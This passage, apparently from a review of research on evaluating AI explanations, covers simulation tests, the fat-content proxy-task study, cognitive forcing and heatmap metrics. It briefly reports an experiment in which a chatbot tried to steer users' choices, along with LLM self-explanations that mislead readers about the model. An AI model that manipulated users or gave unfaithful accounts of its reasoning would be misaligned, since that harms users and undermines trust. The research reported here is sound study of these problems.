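These experiments show that forward simulation can be a poor predictor of decisions, but it tests understanding in a way that a decision study can't. When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the decisions alone don't show whether people misread it or understood it but lacked the knowledge to use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could tell because they measured both understanding and decisions. People with the clear two-feature model understood it best but still failed to correct its mistakes, so a simpler formula would probably not have solved the problem.

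Scoring is also easy, because the right answer is whatever the model outputs. The invented apartment had no selling price, so the researchers could check people's guesses about the model but not their estimates of the price. A bank that tests explanations this way doesn't have to wait years to see who repays, and it can make up as many applicants as it likes, including rare ones.

Simulation can also serve as a minimum requirement. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) asked people to work out a model's result for a given input and for small changes to it. It treats success at these tasks as necessary for calling a model interpretable at that level. People took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations in the model grew. In some jobs, simulation is the task itself, as when a field worker must apply a decision rule from memory. Researchers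 also use simulation to check whether automatic metrics reflect anything that people can do.

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether results from one task of this kind carry over to another. The team included Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed the 2017 levels. Participants worked with sets of if-then rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The three tasks were to predict the system's recommendation, to check whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, and to say whether changing one fact about the alien would change that recommendation.

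The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts they introduced, and how often terms were repeated. Each new concept added about six seconds to response time, for both food and medicine. Each extra line added about one second, and repetition had no clear effect. Designers of rule-based models often try to reduce overlap between rules, which is a form of repetition, but these results suggest they should focus more on limiting new concepts. Surprisingly, people were faster when a concept was written out inside a rule than when it had its own name and definition.

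Of the 21 effects that were statistically significant for food or medicine, 19 clearly had the same direction in both. The ranking of the three kinds of complexity was also the same across tasks, although the questions about changed facts were harder. Lage and colleagues conclude that future studies could use the simple prediction task and get the same results at lower cost.

That conclusion holds only for tasks like these three. Lage and colleagues suggest in their longer technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), that people probably predicted the system's output in the other two tasks too, before checking or comparing. If all three tasks share their main step, it isn't surprising that the same things slow people down. The statistical analysis also estimated one complexity effect for all the tasks together, so the claim that the effect was the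 same in each depends on comparing averages in a graph. None of the tasks required people to judge whether the recommendation was good for the alien, and Lage and colleagues leave it to later work to connect such tasks to finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model.

The study also cost more than the hourly pay suggests, because only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis. Most of the others failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who are fairly comfortable with logic.

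### Five explanation methods, with text and with tables

The apartment formula and the alien rules were complete models that people could read. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, studied explanations of neural networks, which nobody can follow step by step. They first had to fix the test, because LIME explanations display an estimated probability. People asked to predict an output from an input and its LIME explanation can usually read the answer off the explanation.

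Hase and Bansal explained some cases and tested people on others. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output for new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then predicted the new cases a second time. Any improvement could come from the explanations or from the second look. Half the test cases were ones the model got wrong, so that participants could not score well by ignoring the model and giving the true answer. Participants also had to answer every question, so that a method could not look good by covering only a few easy cases.

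For the counterfactual version, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people what change to the input would change the output. Hase and Bansal instead changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

The study compared five methods. LIME and anchors work as described earlier. The prototype method uses a network that classifies each case by its most similar stored example, and shows that example. The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. The composite method combines the other four. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census-style records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The first two columns and the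 last two divide the same answers in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. Among twenty comparisons, about one would reach that threshold by luck even if no explanation had any effect, so both results need repeating. The study was also small, with 2,166 answers from only 32 students, and most of the estimates could be off by eight to ten points or more in either direction. Some of the other methods may help by a useful amount that the experiment could not detect.

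The prototype method did well when people could see the explanation next to the case, and badly when they had to remember it. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. A loan officer would normally have the explanation on the screen, so a poor result on the forward test may reflect the difficulty of remembering the explanation more than its quality.

One failure shows what the explanations lacked. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Hase and Bansal's program changed it to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the model switched to negative. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied after the program removed that word. After seeing an explanation from one of the methods, 7 of 13 people predicted the change correctly, and no method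 improved on the earlier answers.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite got the highest ratings, but the composite didn't clearly improve accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for income records was almost the same. Hase and Bansal found no evidence of a link between ratings and accuracy, though they don't claim the two are unrelated. In Lage and colleagues' study, people's difficulty ratings did follow their response times. People may be better at judging how hard a task was than how much an explanation taught them.

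### Language models that explain their own answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can give reasons for their answers, and these often sound convincing whether or not they reflect how the model reached the answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to this problem. Suppose a model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, it is correct about starfish, but its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

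The score, called simulation precision, is the share of such follow-up questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer. It counts only questions where the reader judges that the explanation logically implies an answer. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the idea to longer outputs such as news summaries. A reader can predict, for example, that a summary will mention the opening ceremony of the Olympics, but cannot predict the summary's exact wording.

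High precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped, since the reader might have guessed the answer anyway. Newer studies therefore ask for the prediction twice. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the two predictions are

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the person or program making the prediction, x the original question, y the model's answer, x′ the new question and e the explanation. The gain in accuracy from the first prediction to the second is the incremental effect of the explanation, but on predicting the model and not on a decision.

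Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this comparison with people. Participants read a yes/no question and the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4), then predicted the robot's answer to a changed version of the question. Their predictions were more accurate when they also read the robot's explanation. The short reasons they wrote for their predictions also suggest that the explanations helped.

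Hong and Roth also ran the test with language models instead of people. With explanations, accuracy rose by about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one, which had more room to improve. The models could apparently decline to answer when they found no basis for a prediction. That would explain why the weaker one scored only 40.5 percent on one set of yes/no questions without explanations. Part of its gain may therefore come from answering more often.

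Most recent work uses language models to make the predictions, which is cheaper, but the results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model it tested helped other models predict its answers, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions made by five different models. After training, the Qwen models' explanations helped the weaker predictors and misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the different mix of tasks may explain why the two papers' results differ.

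Language models can also get good scores without using the explanations, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) shows. Given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, a language model agreed with the model under study well enough to score above 0.7 on several datasets. It could often do this by solving the task itself, a shortcut that Hase and Bansal had blocked by balancing right and wrong predictions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the test to train models to write more faithful reasoning. It tries to block the shortcut with a prompt warning the predicting model that the other model makes mistakes, so assuming correct answers won't work.

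None of these simulation tests measured decisions. Hong and Roth told participants to predict the robot's answer, not to give their own view of the correct answer. A participant who correctly predicted a mistaken answer about starfish would get full marks, whether or not they believed it. Research on older kinds of model often has the same focus. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) tested explanations that help people transfer their understanding of one AI system to a related one, for example from heart disease to diabetes. Its main results concern how well participants understood the AI's decisions and remembered the factors behind them.

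*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does collect people's decisions, although it is not a simulation test. It trains a language model's explanations on people's judgments of whether a text was written by AI and, for comparison, on judgments from a language model told to act like the participants. The people were right 51.3 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the model acting like them was right 76.4 percent of the time. Explanations tuned to that model would suit a reader who is already much better at the task than the people who need help.

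## Fat content of meals: the same explanations under two tasks

The apartment experiments varied the explanation and gave everyone the same tasks, whereas Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, varied the task. One group used two kinds of explanation to predict an AI's answers, and another group used the same two kinds to answer the questions themselves. The two groups preferred different kinds of explanation. Researchers often cite the paper as a warning against testing explanations by forward simulation, a warning that its results on people's opinions support better than its results on accuracy.

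### A simulated AI that judges fat

Participants saw photos of 24 plates of food, each with a yes-or-no question about whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the plate's nutrients. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide how often it failed. They made it right on 75 percent of the plates and had it make mistakes that an image-recognition system might make. On one plate, for example, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

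Each participant saw two kinds of explanation, each for 12 plates. One showed four photos of plates that the AI classed as similar. Buçinca and colleagues call this kind inductive, because the viewer works out a general pattern from particular cases. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. They call this kind deductive, because the viewer applies general facts, such as that bacon is fatty, to the plate.

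In the proxy task, 183 people from Mechanical Turk saw the explanation and the plate's true fat content, and answered the question "What will the AI decide?" In the decision task, 102 people from Mechanical Turk judged the plates themselves, without seeing the true fat content. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation (the output-only arm), and 65 saw its recommendation with an explanation.

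### Preferences and accuracy

| | Similar photos | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** (183 people) | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meal** (65 people) | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
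| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

The two groups preferred different AIs. Buçinca and colleagues asked people in the proxy task which AI they would rather use if they had to evaluate the fat content of food, and 62 percent chose the one with photos. Among people who had just spent ten minutes evaluating the fat content of food, 63 percent chose the one with ingredient lists. Trust ratings showed the same pattern. Each majority is modest, but the gap between the 62 percent and 37 percent who chose photos is too large to put down to chance, even with only 65 people in one of the groups.

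People predicted the AI's answers equally well with photos or lists, but when they judged the meals themselves, the photos helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people agreed with it 37 percent of the time with photos and 52 percent of the time with lists. Because the question had only two answers, these overreliance rates are also the error rates. The difference was statistically significant, although each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. When the AI was right, people were three percentage points more accurate with lists, but that difference was not significant.

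As in the loan example, the overall result depends on the share p of cases in which the AI is right. The averages in the table give

accuracy with photos = 0.78p + 0.63(1 − p)

accuracy with lists = 0.81p + 0.48(1 − p)

When the AI is right 75 percent of the time, as in the experiment, the photos lead by about 74 to 73 percent, which is practically a tie. The two are equal when 0.15(1 − p) = 0.03p, or p ≈ 0.83. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the lists would lead by 79 to 77. But the crossover depends entirely on the lists' three-point advantage when the AI is right, which might be due to chance. If that advantage isn't real, the photos are never worse. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a much better AI the same way as this one.

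The comparison with the other groups is more favourable to explanations than many later results. People without the AI were right 46 percent of the time, slightly below chance. Those given only the AI's recommendation were right 68 percent of the time, and those also given an explanation were right 74 percent of the time. Explanations therefore added six points, though the assisted people still did no better than the AI alone, which was right 75 percent of the time.

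Those six points are less certain than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests. The test treats the 2,016 answers as if each came from a different person, but they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw the recommendation alone. If some people are better than others at judging food, a few skilled or unskilled participants in that small group could produce much of the gap. The comparison of photos with lists avoids this problem because it compares each person's results under one explanation with their own results under the other.

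In the decision task, people's opinions only partly matched their performance. Those who saw explanations rated the AI more helpful than those who saw only its recommendation did (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5), and they also made better decisions. But when they compared the two explanations, 68 percent found the lists more helpful and 65 percent had more trust in the AI that gave them, although they had missed more of that AI's mistakes. A designer who relied on these preferences would have picked the explanation that left more errors uncorrected. These users had no special training, and the later study of fraud analysts addresses whether professionals judge their tools any better.

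### What two explanations can show

The experiment cannot establish that the proxy task is uncorrelated with the actual task, although Ranjay Krishna sums it up that way in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, writing that the proxy task "doesn't correlate" with the actual one. Measuring a correlation across explanations requires many explanations, each scored on both tasks. The experiment compared only two, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The two explanations also had equal prediction scores, so no correlation can be calculated.

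Buçinca and colleagues tested a weaker claim, that results on proxy tasks "may not predict" results on real decisions. One clear counterexample is enough to support it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, interprets the result with the same caution. It recommends that researchers either find out how current proxy tasks relate to performance or devise new ones with "a verified connection to actual tasks".

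The strength of the counterexample depends on what the proxy task was supposed to predict. It wrongly predicted which explanation people would like, but it correctly predicted overall accuracy, since both tasks produced a tie. It failed to predict which explanation would help people catch the AI's mistakes, showing no difference where the decision task showed a 15-point difference. That is a serious failure, since catching mistakes is one of the main reasons for having explanations. But a test that misses a difference is less misleading than one that favors the worse option, and the proxy task did not favor the worse option on accuracy.

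The proxy task was also a weak test of understanding. The true fat content was on the screen, so participants could ignore the explanation, compare the fat content with the threshold, and assume the AI would be right. This strategy would have scored 75 percent, well above participants' actual score of 64 percent. Hase and Bansal's test prevented this shortcut. The experiment also had no participants predict the AI's answers without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either explanation made the AI more predictable. A better simulation test might have found the difference that this one missed.

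The tasks also differed in other ways. The researchers paid $5 for the decision task and $2 for the proxy task. In the decision task, the text above the photos told people whether the similar plates exceeded the fat threshold. The proxy task left this out because it would have given away the answer. The reversal in opinions may therefore come partly from what was on the screen, since the explanations were not quite the same with and without the fat label. An experimenter could hide the true fat content in both tasks, but the screens would still differ, because the decision task shows the AI's recommendation and the proxy task asks people to predict it.

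The decision task was itself a substitute for a real-world decision. Buçinca and colleagues class it as application-grounded because ordinary people are the intended users of a nutrition aid. But few people need to decide whether fat makes up 30 percent of the nutrients on a plate, and these participants didn't eat the meal or lose money if they were wrong. *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), a blog post on experiments of this kind, argues that researchers can't be sure how well their setting imitates the real task and should at least describe it precisely.

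Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and report the same main results in terms of statistical significance. They describe the replication in one sentence, without sample sizes or averages, so a reader can't tell whether the differences were as large the second time. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) finds that less than a tenth of the papers he has read in this field make their data openly available. He advises readers to change their views only slightly in response to a new result until independent, preregistered replications agree. By that standard, the reversal in preferences is a good reason to check a proxy task before relying on it, but not to assume that the next one will mislead.

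Defenders of forward simulation can accept this result and still find the test useful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites the experiment and grants that explanations that help people predict an AI don't necessarily help them perform better with it. It still treats prediction as a minimum, because an explanation that doesn't help people predict the AI in a controlled task, where outside knowledge is no use, probably won't improve their decisions either. The meal experiment suggests an exception. A viewer learns something about food from four photos of high-fat meals, and that could improve a decision even if the viewer learns nothing about the AI.

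### Who does the work of checking

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort, which people tend to avoid unless something motivates or forces them to make it. People asked to predict the AI have to study its explanation, so they prefer the kind that is easier to use. In the proxy task, 61 percent said that the ingredient lists took more thought. People judging a meal can accept the recommendation without reading the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists too demanding, skipped them and followed the AI. People may also have thought that the AI with the harder explanation was more competent, which would explain why they trusted it more.

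This account fits the higher overreliance with lists, but the researchers did not measure effort or attention in the decision task. Participants could also take a shortcut in the proxy task by using the true fat content, so the task required less study of the explanations than the account assumes.

The photos may have had a simpler advantage in making the AI's mistakes easier to spot. On one plate, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Four photos of fries next to the churros make the mistake visible at a glance, and anyone who spots it can answer a yes-or-no question correctly without knowing anything about nutrition. A list that includes bacon for a plate of apples and beets is just as wrong, but the viewer has to read it and compare it with the picture.

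Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) develop this point into a general theory in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right, and rely on it blindly when checking isn't worth the effort. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. Many explanations in earlier experiments did not. For example, estimating the calories in each listed ingredient and adding them up takes about as much effort as estimating the total from the photo.

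They tested the theory in five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in hard ones, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. These results conflict with the idea that people overrely unless something forces them to think. They also suggest that a proxy task could misjudge an explanation simply because predicting the AI and checking its answer take different amounts of work. Mazes are a favourable case, though, because a person can fully confirm an answer by tracing the route, whereas a loan officer can't confirm that an applicant will repay.

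### Thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues brought 11 people, mostly graduate students, into the lab to find out why people preferred one explanation. The participants did the decision task while thinking aloud, a standard way to study how people use software. The researchers expected the same preferences as in the online decision task. Instead, 8 of the 11 preferred the photos, 9 trusted them more and 10 found them easier to understand, much like the people who had predicted the AI's output.

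If 37 percent of people prefer photos, as in the online decision task, the chance that 8 or more out of 11 would do so is about 2 percent. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them than they otherwise would. If so, think-aloud studies have the same flaw as proxy tasks, even when participants are making the real decision. The study gives good reason to suspect this but doesn't confirm it, because the students also differed from the online workers in age, education and setting, and no comparable group did the task in silence in the same lab.

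In their comments, many participants said that errors were easier to identify with photos, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when they had photos. Some didn't notice that the main plate showed a different food, and others thought it looked similar enough. With photos, one participant often judged the meal first and used the AI to confirm that judgment, whereas people tended to examine the lists before deciding.

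*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) also compared examples with another kind of explanation while people thought aloud. The 26 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or what job an online biography described. They first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. For half of the cases the explanation was a set of LIME weights, and for the other half it was the two most similar past cases, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right on 62.5 percent of the cases.

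| | Alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Accuracy was higher with either explanation when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the weights lowered people's accuracy below its unaided level, but the similar cases did not. With similar cases, people achieved complementary performance on both tasks. One participant complained that highlighted words in the biographies made them "think less".

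As in the meal experiment, examples could expose the AI's mistakes, but they did so differently. Chen, Liao and colleagues showed the true answer for each past case, so people could see when the AI had been wrong about similar people. The AI was never wrong about both past cases when it was right about the current one, so two wrong cases were a reliable warning. The meal photos didn't show the AI's past mistakes. Chen, Liao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature-based explanations, so the format alone doesn't determine how well an explanation works.

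They call their numbers exploratory, and nobody in the study saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. They acknowledge that thinking aloud may have made people more engaged than usual. If Buçinca and colleagues are right about the effect of thinking aloud, seeing similar cases might help people less when they work in silence. The study has no proxy task, so it supports one finding from the meal study but doesn't test whether results on a simulation task predict results on decisions.

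### Making people think first

If people overrely on AI because they don't engage with its explanations, a design that makes them engage should help. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for a similar purpose. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgments as people make them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, one made them wait 30 seconds, and one showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

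The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and swap it for one with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. Unlike in the earlier experiment, rejecting the AI's answer did not reveal the right one, because each step had about ten options. The simulated AI was again right 75 percent of the time.

| Correct answers | No AI | AI and explanation shown at once | AI and explanation with forcing |
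|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong, from 8 to 27 percent. People without any AI still did better, at 49 percent. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference. The averages imply that the share of best swaps fell from about 46 to 41 percent on meals where the AI was right, which cancelled the gain on the others. Vasconcelos and colleagues also criticize the forcing designs for reducing reliance on correct advice.

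In the experiment, people who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but did not rate them significantly lower on trust or preference. The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, these people's share of best swaps rose from 2 to 11 percent, while the rise from 3 to 6 percent among other people was not significant.

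Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos connect these results to the 2020 experiment. They reason that if a proxy task is a strong form of cognitive forcing, it will make people look better at using explanations than they would be in an ordinary decision. The inference is plausible, but the new experiment couldn't test it because it had no proxy task. It also had no group that saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so it can't show whether forcing made people study the explanations or just made them more willing to follow their own judgment.

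Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tried to tell these apart. They reasoned that people who think about an explanation should learn from it. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, with help from a simulated AI on some questions. They later answered new questions that depended on the same facts, such as that avocados are high in fat.

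People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions at the time but learned no more than people who were only told whether they had been right. The same was true when they decided first and could then change their answer, one of the designs that had reduced overreliance in 2021. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that this design may reduce overreliance because people reflect on what they already know, without combining it with the AI's information. When participants saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer from it, they made better decisions and also learned, and a second sample gave the same result. The AI was never wrong in these experiments, so they cannot show whether giving only explanations would also reduce overreliance.

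Later attempts at cognitive forcing have had mixed results. In two experiments, one on finding shortest paths and one on correcting spelling and grammar, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations that left people to work out the rest. These reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 150 people, tested warnings against a chatbot that tried to steer users' choices. A simple warning at the right moment cut the share of steered choices that people accepted from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the experiment found no detectable benefit over no warning, though with 30 people in each group it could have missed a small one.

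De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that almost all of this evidence comes from single short sessions. A 30-second wait may prompt people to think about the first dozen meals but annoy them by the hundredth loan application.

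## Do automatic scores predict what people can do?

Automatic metrics can score far more explanations than any user study can test. They would be very useful if explanations with higher scores also helped people more. Since 2021, several teams have tested whether they do, mostly with image heatmaps (also called saliency maps).

Earlier experiments had cast doubt on how much people learn from heatmaps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. They were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people with heatmaps predicted a classifier's output correctly 60.7 percent of the time. Some heatmaps may still be much better than others,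 and a good metric would give those higher scores.

### How the scores work

Deletion and insertion test faithfulness by altering the image. For deletion, a program blacks out pixels, starting with those that the heatmap marks as most important, and records the model's probability for its original answer after each step. If the heatmap has found what the model relies on, the probability drops quickly. The score is the area under the curve, so lower is better:

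deletion score = (1/n) × Σ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2, summed over k = 1 to n

Here n is the number of steps and pₖ is the probability after k steps. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure that a photo shows a dog, and the program removes the photo in four patches. With invented numbers, two heatmaps might give these results:

| Order of removal | Start | 1 patch gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | 4 gone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
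| Face, body, grass, sky | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Sky, grass, body, face | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Insertion starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.50, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the insertion score is 0.66.

Blacking out a dog's face produces a picture unlike anything in the model's training data, so the probability may fall because the picture is strange, even if the face didn't matter. A variant called ROAR deals with this by retraining the model after each removal. Another problem, noted in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), is that a method that blacks out pixels to produce its explanations has an advantage on a metric that does the same.

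Researchers can also measure faithfulness without altering any inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define the consistency of an explanation as the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same output:

consistency(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

where f gives the model's output and e the explanation. If ten loan applicants get the explanation "low income" and the model refuses nine of them, the consistency for each refused applicant is 0.9. SHAP always scores a perfect 1, because its contributions add up to the output, so two cases with identical contributions must have identical outputs. Yet SHAP can credit years in the job for a prediction that depends only on income, as in the earlier loan example. An explanation can therefore be perfectly consistent and still name the wrong feature.

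Overlap metrics compare the heatmap with a region that people have marked, usually a box around the object. For intersection over union (IoU), a program keeps only the hottest part of the heatmap and calculates

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one region

If the human box covers 100 squares of a grid, the hot region covers 60, and 40 squares lie in both, the IoU is 40 / (100 + 60 − 40), or 0.33. Weakly supervised localisation draws a new box around the hot region and passes the heatmap if that box's IoU with the human box is above 0.5. The pointing game only checks whether the hottest point lies inside the human box, so the same heatmap could pass one test and fail the other. Lee (2022) warns in teaching slides that how a program draws its box can significantly affect the results.

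Overlap metrics are based on the assumption that the model uses the object, so, like coherence scores, they can give a misleading explanation a high score. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of huskies and wolves, and it relied on the background, such as snow. A faithful heatmap for that classifier would highlight the background and score poorly on overlap metrics.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

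In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared overlap scores with people's decisions. They showed 320 lay participants photos with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Half the participants saw photos from ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied categories, and half saw photos from Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds. Each person judged 30 photos with one kind of help, and at least 30 people tried each kind.

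| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of whatever stands out | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that most raise the model's score for its answer. A separate program with no access to the classifier produced the heatmap of whatever stands out in the image, so that heatmap could match the classifier's reasons only by coincidence. People did about as well with this heatmap as with Grad-CAM. For this task, a heatmap's faithfulness seems to have made little difference.

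The percentages depend on an unusual mix of photos. The classifier was right on a third of them and wrong on another third. The rest were adversarial photos, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 percent of the time, more often than any group was on the dog photos.

Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for the unaltered photos to match how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8 percent of the time, and people who also saw the best heatmap reached 88.8 percent. On the dog photos, the rule was right 81.1 percent of the time. People did worse with confidence alone or with a heatmap, and only those who saw similar photos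 did better, at 82.9 percent. Heatmaps can evidently help people judge familiar objects, but not breeds they can't tell apart.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the metrics on photos that the classifier had labelled correctly, by comparing each heatmap's overlap scores with people's accuracy on that photo. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for IoU, 0.15 for weakly supervised localisation and 0.21 for the pointing game, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on the dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both collections.

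The true relation could be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest. Only about two people judged each photo with a given heatmap, since each group had about 32 people who each saw 30 of the 450 photos. Accuracy based on two judgments is noisy, and this noise would lower the correlation of even an excellent metric. The test also left out every photo the classifier got wrong, because the human-drawn boxes mark the true object, not the one the classifier named. The right decision on the remaining photos was always to accept, so the correlations cannot show whether a better overlap score helps people catch mistakes.

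Eleven machine-learning researchers did the same task on ImageNet. The five shown Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68 percent of the time, and the six shown similar photos were right 77 percent of the time. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but heatmaps were not obviously more useful to people familiar with them.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues tested faithfulness scores instead of overlap, and compared whole methods instead of single heatmaps. Their participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, studied five images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. A baseline group studied the same images and predictions with no heatmaps. The usefulness of a method after K training images is

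usefulness = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

On the husky and wolf pictures, for example, people trained with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5 percent over the three rounds and the baseline group averaged 61.6 percent. The score is the ratio of the two, 1.34. A score below 1 means the heatmaps made people worse at predicting the model's output. The study measured only this kind of prediction, called forward simulation, so nobody had to decide whether to rely on the model.

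The wolf problem used a model that wrongly relied on the background. In the leaf problem, people had to work out how a model distinguished two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. The fox problem used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet model often confused. After screening, Colin and colleagues analysed data from about 240 people per problem, roughly 30 for each method.

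| Heatmap method | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control, unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

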